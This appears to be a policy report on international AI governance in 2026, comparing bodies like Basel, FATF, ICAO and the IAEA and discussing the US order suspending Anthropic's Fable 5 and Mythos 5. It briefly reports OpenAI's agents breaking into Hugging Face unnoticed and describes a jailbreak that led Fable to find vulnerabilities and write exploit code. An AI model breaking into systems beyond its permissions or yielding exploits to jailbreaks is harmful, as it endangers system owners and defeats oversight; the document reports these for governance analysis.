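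On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several labs about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

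The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one. They may also struggle to show that customers lost anything, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within days of calling for a slowdown. But the case could make the labs more cautious about talking to each other, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

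The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between companies control its safety, a view similar to Altman's.

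Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver. The Associated Press reported that Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. The two may have had different work in mind. Common tests and incident reports probably don't need a waiver, but an agreed pause might.

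The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could make that line clearer. They are rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt Collaboration Guidelines* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Safe harbours are categories of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. The investment firm a16z (2026) also wants them for shared evaluations and information about misuse, but thinks exchanges about future output and innovation plans should stay "highly suspect". a16z invests in startups, so it has an interest in keeping the big labs from coordinating, but its distinction is sensible.

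In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation fits within existing law. The Chamber reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For example, they can already ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a particular plan.

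So antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to the slowdown that Hassabis would let his body coordinate than to the tasks reported for the Standards Authority. Federal oversight would have eased the antitrust problem for the slowdown too. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not stop members of the New York Stock Exchange from fixing their commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise the rates. Without their proposed overseer, the three labs may have lost their best legal protection for an agreement to pause.

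### Costs for small firms

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Part of the worry is that a demanding standard would cost smaller companies more, because they would have to hire the lawyers and security teams that the largest labs already employ.

The usual reply is to exempt every company below the frontier, as Hassabis would. The Standards Authority could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. Suppose it costs $300 million a year to run and its members have a combined revenue of $150 billion, so each pays 0.2% of its revenue. A newcomer with revenue of $500 million would pay $1 million. But a lab with revenue of $100 billion would pay $200 million, and the Standards Authority would find it hard to discipline a member that could leave and take two-thirds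 of the budget with it.

Lower fees also wouldn't give Cohere a vote. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects that a few large labs might write them to suit themselves. According to 李, the planners don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers. Those left out avoid the cost, but they might join only after the founders have set the thresholds and tests.

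Companies can use such control to keep out rivals. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. Many states and cities wrote that code into law, so the vote helped keep plastic conduit off the market. The Supreme Court ruled against the steel companies in 1988. If the Standards Authority's founders wrote a standard that no open model could meet, they might end up in court for the same reason. They could reduce both the legal risk and the suspicion by giving most of the votes to people who don't work for any lab and by publishing the reasons for each threshold.

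### Members who leave or ignore the rules

A lab could also join the Standards Authority, gain good publicity and leave when the rules became burdensome. As Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows, the lab could justify leaving simply by saying that competitors outside the body were getting ahead.

Customers and insurers could make it costly for a lab to leave the standards body. Many American shops won't stock a toaster without the safety mark of UL, a private testing company, even though the law doesn't generally require it. If hospitals, banks and government departments bought only certified models, a lab that left would lose those customers as well as its reputation. Like Altman's forum, though, this would do little to restrain a lab that kept its strongest model for its own research.

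State law could also help. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. If a lab wrote the Standards Authority's rules into its framework, those voluntary rules would become legally binding on it. The lab could still rewrite the framework, but only publicly, and $1 million is very little to a company that loses billions in a quarter. The larger benefit might be giving a state official a legal reason to ask what the lab had done.

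Foreign labs have even less reason to take part. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, the only incentive Hassabis offers them is that they would eventually need to pass the tests to reach the American market. The Standards Authority can't offer that incentive without a law behind it. Market access also wouldn't sway a government that built a powerful model only for its own army. Kahn points out that such a model could still endanger people everywhere.

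## Which existing international bodies could an AI forum copy?

A standards body run by three American companies has no authority over foreign governments. Other industries have had to get governments to follow common rules, and in July Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models for his forum. These precedents differ a great deal. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, whereas the main standard-setter for banks has no legal power. None of the bodies behind them can fine a company or shut down a plant, so they depend on national governments to punish violations.

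### The jobs a forum could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to list systematically what an international AI body might do. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write it, as did Yoshua Bengio. Four of the eight jobs it lists concern the technology itself: doing safety research, building agreement about risks and benefits, developing frontier models, and giving more countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

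Altman's forum would assess models, set standards and share access. Combining these jobs in one body could put the experts who judge a model's dangers under pressure to approve one that members are waiting for. The IAEA has had a similar tension since 1957 because its statute requires it both to spread nuclear energy and to keep its help from serving any military purpose. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) wants an AI agency to have the same dual mandate. This mandate would at least give countries without frontier labs a reason to join.

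Ho and colleagues point to two examples for sharing access to AI: Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries, and the IAEA's fuel bank, a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan for members that can no longer buy reactor fuel on the market. Something similar for AI might have helped the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June. But unlike reactor fuel, which gets used up, a leaked model can be copied indefinitely, so an AI bank would probably have to keep the models on its own computers and let countries send in their questions.

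CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a precedent for joint research. An AI version would bring leading safety researchers together and give them computing power and access to frontier models. Ho and colleagues doubt that labs would readily hand over models that visitors might copy. They also worry it would draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see problems as they arise. Part-time appointments would help with the second problem, and some research, such as designing tests, only requires querying a model.

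*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that many authors think it would be inappropriate to copy one institution whole, and that several prefer to combine parts of different bodies.

### Agreeing on the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only assesses science. Nearly all governments belong to it. They nominate scientists, who review published research instead of doing their own. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, but every change has to be consistent with the scientists' full report. Because governments have approved the summary, it is awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", so it does not check what countries do about their emissions.

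An AI version of the IPCC would have much less research to review. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found relatively little on the risks of advanced AI, and the labs still hold much of the best evidence. It would also have to work much faster. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. At that pace, an AI assessment that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would come out between 2028 and 2030. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less political panels might keep up better, though governments would find their conclusions easier to ignore.

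The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, so governments have already started this work. But agreement on the science doesn't guarantee that countries will keep cooperating. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### Rules that countries write into their own law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no legal power, but its standards end up binding most of the world's large banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. Its members are now 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to the committee's own history.

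The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". The members decide by consensus, and each promises to put the standards into its own law by an agreed date and let the others review the result. In 1988 they agreed that a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that can absorb losses, should equal at least 8% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. National regulators enforced the rule, and virtually every country with international banks adopted it, including many outside the Committee.

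The Basel Committee checks its members with a colour-coded public dashboard and published reviews. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU's version of the capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty. Countries face almost no sanctions for writing weak rules, although banks that break national rules can be punished heavily.

The Basel process is also slow. Basel II, the second set of capital rules, took almost six years to prepare and came out in 2004. Its weaknesses were apparent before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The last parts of its replacement, Basel III, were due in January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the new rules on market risk were in force in nearly 40% of member jurisdictions. By March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or were about to, according to the Basel Committee's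 *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

Basel is also a warning about letting companies measure their own risks. From 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate some of the capital they needed, and Basel II extended this to loans. If the bank with €1 billion of loans had a model that rated them half as risky as the standard method did, it needed only €40 million of capital. During the financial crisis many people lost faith in the figures banks reported. The Committee's final reforms therefore stop a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure, so this bank would need at least €58 million.

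A forum could treat AI tests the same way. A lab whose own tests went well might earn lighter safeguards, but only up to a limit. Above that limit, it would have to keep the standard safeguards however safe the model looked in those tests.

### Blacklists and flight bans

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, puts more pressure on countries. It has about 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries visit each jurisdiction, read its laws and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list".

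FATF can't fine anyone, but when it lists a country, banks elsewhere examine that country's payments more closely or refuse them, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and got off it in 2022, after completing 34 agreed reforms.

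Being listed has much less effect on a country that can do without foreign banks or has already lost access to them. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years. FATF also seems gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF never put it on either list. An AI forum that copied this habit would be lenient with the country where most of the leading labs are.

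The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards for aviation. It audits governments instead of airlines, checking whether each has suitable laws, qualified inspectors and a working licensing system, and publishes the results. Each country decides how to respond. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their home regulator falls short of ICAO's standards, and China and the EU have related policies.

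Mexico was a milder case. In May 2021 the American regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico passed. The restriction also applied to well-run airlines, which was unfair but gave them a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

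Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. A foreign airline has to land its planes, so the destination country can turn them away, and a crash is very hard to hide. OpenAI did not notice when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and an audit of the American government's laws and inspectors would probably not have detected the break-in either.

### Inspectors with a route to the Security Council

The IAEA comes closest to what most people think of as a "watchdog", and nearly every country belongs to it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons has to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the country's records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They aim to detect quickly whether a country has diverted enough material for a bomb,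 which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The IAEA schedules some inspections and carries out others at short notice. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, so the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to accept. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the protocol lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, such as dust that may contain traces of enriched uranium.

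If the IAEA finds a violation, its board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. This is the strongest penalty any of these bodies has, but it requires the great powers to agree. The board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993 for refusing an inspection, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" seldom mention its biggest problem, which is that the five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to accept the IAEA's safeguards. Their voluntary agreements cover only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The system was designed to stop other countries from catching up with them. An AI forum would have to inspect the leaders, because the most dangerous models are likely to appear in the United States or China first.

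Belfield also answers three common objections. The first is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. He replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. The second is that the IAEA has failed, but he says that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful. The third is that inspectors can't count software as they count uranium. He replies that training a frontier model takes a huge amount of visible equipment and power.

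His own design would use that equipment as leverage. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor companies and data centres, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. He expects the agency to develop gradually, like the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that anyone who proposes such an agency should specify what its inspectors would attest to, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response to a violation would escalate. Altman's op-ed specified none of these.

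The table compares the five bodies.

| Body | Who joins | What it sets | How it checks | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nearly all governments | No rules; summaries of climate science | No checks | Nothing |
| Basel Committee | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Minimum standards for banks | Public dashboard and published reviews | Countries get a bad grade; national regulators punish banks |
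| FATF | About 40 members; over 200 jurisdictions follow its standards | Standards against money laundering and terrorist financing | Visits by experts from other countries | Public listing, after which banks become wary |
| ICAO | 193 countries | Minimum standards for aviation | Audits of governments | Other countries may restrict their airlines |
| IAEA | Nearly all countries | Safeguards on nuclear material | Inspections of nuclear sites | Referral to the UN Security Council |

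### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues based their design on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization, whose audits can lead ports to detain or turn away a country's ships. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, and national regulators would deal with the companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met the common standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The standards might require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

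One reason to certify countries is secrecy. Governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about each other's technology, and the United States would not want foreign inspectors inside OpenAI. Under this design, American officials would inspect OpenAI, and the international auditors would check the officials' work. Small countries that couldn't afford such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

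Members would use trade to penalize uncertified countries. They would ban imports of products that relied on AI from those countries, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those tied to trade and finance did much better.

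Countries often leave it to each other to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues propose making the import ban itself a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with violators would then lose its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. But the threat of losing certification depends on the size of the group. If one or two of the largest markets left, membership would be worth less to everyone else, and others might leave too.

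Suppose the government of Velland, the invented country with no frontier lab, stops enforcing the rules. In Altman's forum, Velland's companies could lose access to American models. Under Trager and colleagues' design, they could also lose foreign customers for anything they had made with AI, including the vaccines that Tessel designed. Both designs would give the government good reason to enforce the rules.

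The two designs differ more when the violator is the United States. Altman's forum would have nothing to withhold, because the United States already has the models. Other members of a certification scheme could refuse to buy American AI products, which would cost the labs a lot of money. But they would have to do without all of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini while Washington threatened to retaliate. Few governments would keep that up for long, so the scheme would probably restrain Velland much more effectively than it would restrain the United States. The scheme also covers only civilian AI.

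### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter design that would cover military projects. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would check compliance.

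The treaty would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low enough that nobody could legally train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

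To make the limit enforceable, the treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to operate in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

But a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. So they also want to restrict research into better training methods, which is the most controversial part of the treaty. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think a ban on large training runs would eventually fail without them.

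The treaty borrows heavily from nuclear agreements. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT, but the IAEA still inspects its nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues would copy that arrangement in their treaty. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a dangerous project by other means. The NPT has lasted even though four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it, but a single failure would end this treaty if superintelligence is as dangerous as its drafters believe.

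The draft treaty's Executive Council would have to approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence services to detect violations by the other. They admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. A forum like Altman's could provide those, though he has never proposed anything as strict as the treaty.

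### Taking up the companies' offer

The AI executives at Evian wanted something milder. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". On 1 July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 to accept the offer, but said that governments and civil society should write the standards with the companies and that the result should be enforceable.

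The commentary also calls for standards on how AI companies treat other businesses, such as whether they let outside developers connect to their systems and obtain computing power. It warns that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national rules and give governments an excuse to do nothing more. This concern is reasonable, but competition rules would probably slow agreement. Governments that agree on how to test whether an AI model helps with pathogens may still disagree about who should get cheap access to an American data centre.

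Civil society also needs votes to restrain the companies. Trager and colleagues describe one model, the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber. Its General Assembly has three chambers with equal voting power, for environmental, social and economic interests, so timber companies can't outvote the other two chambers however many join. A forum could give labs, governments and independent groups a third of the votes each, though the United States might not accept a body in which it could be outvoted.

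For enforcement, Brookings cites FATF and the Basel Committee. It says that G7 leaders created the Committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but the Committee dates from 1974 and took until 1988 to agree on its first capital standard. This error makes Basel look like a quick response to an emergency. The crisis did lead to Basel III, but by then supervisors had worked together for decades and could use an existing institution.

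Brookings is right that banks must follow Basel's rules in countries that have adopted them. National law makes the rules binding, so international standards can be enforceable without a treaty or a world regulator. OpenAI's September standards would work in much the same way, except that Basel's members promise to pass the laws by a deadline and let other members check that they have.

### Why AI is harder than banks, planes and uranium

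The Basel Committee could assume that every member already had a banking supervisor with legal powers. The United States still has no AI statute, so an AI forum modeled on it would have no American law to work through. Congress would probably have to pass something like one of the three pending bills before the forum could bind the most important labs.

The AI companies' lead over governments makes this problem worse. When the IAEA began, governments controlled most nuclear technology and employed many of the people who understood it, whereas private companies control frontier AI. Banks and airlines are mostly private too, but their regulators have had decades to build expertise.

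Software also crosses borders much more easily than planes or uranium. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so many groups that could never build one could use a stolen copy. An import ban would have to deal with products made using an uncertified model at any stage, and customs officers can't identify those by inspecting them. Trager and colleagues concede that controlling software would require new kinds of export controls.

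Training a model is easier to control than its later use. Belfield expects that, if recent trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 will use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while the specialised goods that countries control to prevent nuclear proliferation have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A forum could therefore have more leverage over who trains a frontier model than the IAEA's members have over who builds a centrifuge. It would have much less leverage over who uses the model afterwards, which favours rules that apply before training.

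That advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and treaties take years to negotiate. The first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years. A forum could adapt faster if its founding agreement settled only who decides and how, and left the tests and thresholds to a technical body that could revise them quickly. Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of their technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

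## Should the forum be led by the United States, and should China belong?

The founders of a forum must first decide who may join and who will lead. For AI, the argument is mostly about the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

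### A coalition of democracies without China

At the Evian lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape the rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relays CNBC's reporting from unnamed sources. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components among themselves, excluding China. He also wanted them to work together on AI risks in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

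Structured access means a developer keeps a model on its own computers and decides who may use it and for what. Anthropic already does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and blocks many questions about hacking and biology, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. In Amodei's coalition, a German power company might qualify for Mythos while a Chinese one got access to neither.

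The best argument for a closed coalition is that safety work involves sharing secrets. A useful warning about a new model might describe how it broke into a power station, and the US government would be very unlikely to send that to China. The members would also control most of the world's advanced chips, so they could enforce their rules without waiting for China to agree. And if they are well ahead, they can give up some of their lead to do more testing.

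PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) calls the idea "a kind of NATO for AI". The comparison is fair, and it points to a weakness, because members of an alliance against China would worry that being cautious would give China time to catch up.

### A US-led body that China can join

On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led body with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he suggested building it by connecting CAISI with other countries' safety institutes. He compared it to the IAEA, which includes China.

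The case for including China is the same as in the two-lab game. Neither the United States nor China has much reason to slow down until an agreement covers both. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in 1957, during an arms race. But the United States did not lead the agency. Both countries had seats on its board, and neither had a veto. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for including a rival, but a poor one for American leadership.

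Sharing models with China would be harder than sharing rules. OpenAI and Anthropic complain that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer guardrails. If members got access to the models, as they would in Altman's forum, China would have more outputs to copy.

### A body for every country

The third position is that the forum should belong to the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. A hacker can run a downloaded model from any country, including one that a smaller forum might leave out. A universal body would also give a vote to countries that have no AI labs but will be subject to the rules.

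The usual objection to a UN forum is that 193 governments can agree only on something weak. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting where officials and experts doubted that the UN General Assembly would produce much without specific cooperation between the United States and China. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions.

### Where Altman's wording falls

Altman and OpenAI have described the membership differently each time. A month after inviting China, Lehane told reporters at Evian that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Two weeks later, in the Financial Times, Altman offered the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" and did not mention democracy.

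Read literally, Altman's wording is closer to OpenAI's position in May than to Amodei's, because membership would depend on how a country behaves, not on how it chooses its government. China could join by accepting the audits, but the United States would lead the forum and, if it also controlled certification, could find a reason to refuse China. Altman may have been vague on purpose, since naming China as a member would have lost him the White House's support and excluding it would have weakened the comparison with the IAEA.

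### How the leaders answered

The leaders at Evian mostly favoured a forum without China. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), which draws on interviews and one participant's detailed notes, reports that speakers mentioned China several times and feared it was becoming a real competitor, partly because it has the energy that the most powerful models need. French President Emmanuel Macron, the host, said the G7 would create a platform for "a couple of democracies to define standards", and planned a meeting of ministers in September to shape it.

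Macron also wanted those democracies to share AI. He said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their order against Anthropic "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. He told reporters he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. France would spend more on its own AI industry in case it did.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that a few days earlier he had said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify". Canada had also just announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. These positions are compatible, because a country can accept American leadership for lack of a better choice and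 still prepare for it to fail.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, was more suspicious. He told Politico that an American company could become "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. Mistral competes with the American labs, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but smaller American companies share his worry about regulatory capture.

According to Mensch, nobody at the lunch directly addressed the order against Anthropic. This was strange, because the order had just shown the other six governments the risk of depending on American AI.

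### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

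American allies had good reason to want Mythos in particular. Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, including some that provide healthcare, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). At Evian, leaders discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that this would create a hierarchy among allies, with some trusted and others not.

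The first trusted partners were American. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported. OpenAI announced similar limits on GPT-5.6 the same day.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its foreign partners.

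The order probably prevented very little hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write code to exploit one of them. These are the company's own tests, and the government may have known something it did not disclose. A few days of caution about a model that is extremely good at hacking is also reasonable. But after two weeks of talks, the main technical change was a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and also interrupts harmless programming more often.

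### Can members rely on the leader?

The foreign customers who lost access had not broken any rule. If Tessel, the drug company in Velland, had passed the forum's audit on the morning of 12 June, it would still have lost Fable that evening. An American export order would override the forum's certificate unless the United States had agreed to limit its own powers.

Members could not easily predict the next order either. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". A foreign government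 therefore depends on an American review whose threshold it can't see and which companies don't feel free to refuse.

A forum could make access to American AI more dependable by requiring the United States to give notice before suspending it, share its evidence with other members and restore access by a fixed date unless they agreed to an extension. In an emergency, the United States might have to suspend access without notice. The requirement to share evidence would matter more than the notice period, because it would help members tell a security problem from a trade dispute.

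They would also need an agreed way to judge how serious a problem is. Anthropic has begun drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score close to zero on the first measure, because older models could do the same things. A forum might let its leader suspend access only if a jailbreak's total score is above a certain threshold. Governments should set that threshold, because the companies have an interest in making it high.

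A president could ignore all of this. A law passed by Congress would be stronger, and Anthropic itself wants any power to block models to be based on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Access as a reward and as a threat

Lehane said at Evian that creating standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Axios describes Altman's July forum similarly, with access to models and markets as the leverage that makes countries comply. The strength of that leverage depends on how much better American models are than the alternatives available to a country.

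The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. On some tasks there is no lag, since Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The best models that anyone can download are also Chinese, and no government can take a model back from people who have copied it.

A lead of some months is still an advantage in cybersecurity, where the side with the better model finds the flaw first. It matters less to Tessel, which could probably design most of its vaccines with an older model. So the threat of losing access would influence governments and banks that fear attack more than it would ordinary businesses.

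A coalition could try to keep Chinese labs further behind. The chip trade Amodei proposed at Evian would exclude China, which would leave its labs with less computing power for training new models.

But each use of the threat encourages other countries to find substitutes. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switches access on and off, and some European lawmakers now call that power a "kill switch". Tanner and colleagues report that several firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. Countries have more reason to look for another supplier when they lose access for no stated reason, because they can't regain it by complying with a known rule.

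### Countries that would take the rules

Most governments will never have a frontier lab, and their priorities differ from those of the people at the Evian lunch. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, meaning the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI itself. Most other groups put safety first. A forum that offered only safety rules and a subscription to American models would leave out what many of its members wanted most.

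Even countries that have sided with the United States want more certainty. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order against Anthropic has since led many of them to ask for reassurance about access to American models.

China has made these countries a different offer. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for "a just and equitable system" of global AI governance (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). According to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and announced the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement.

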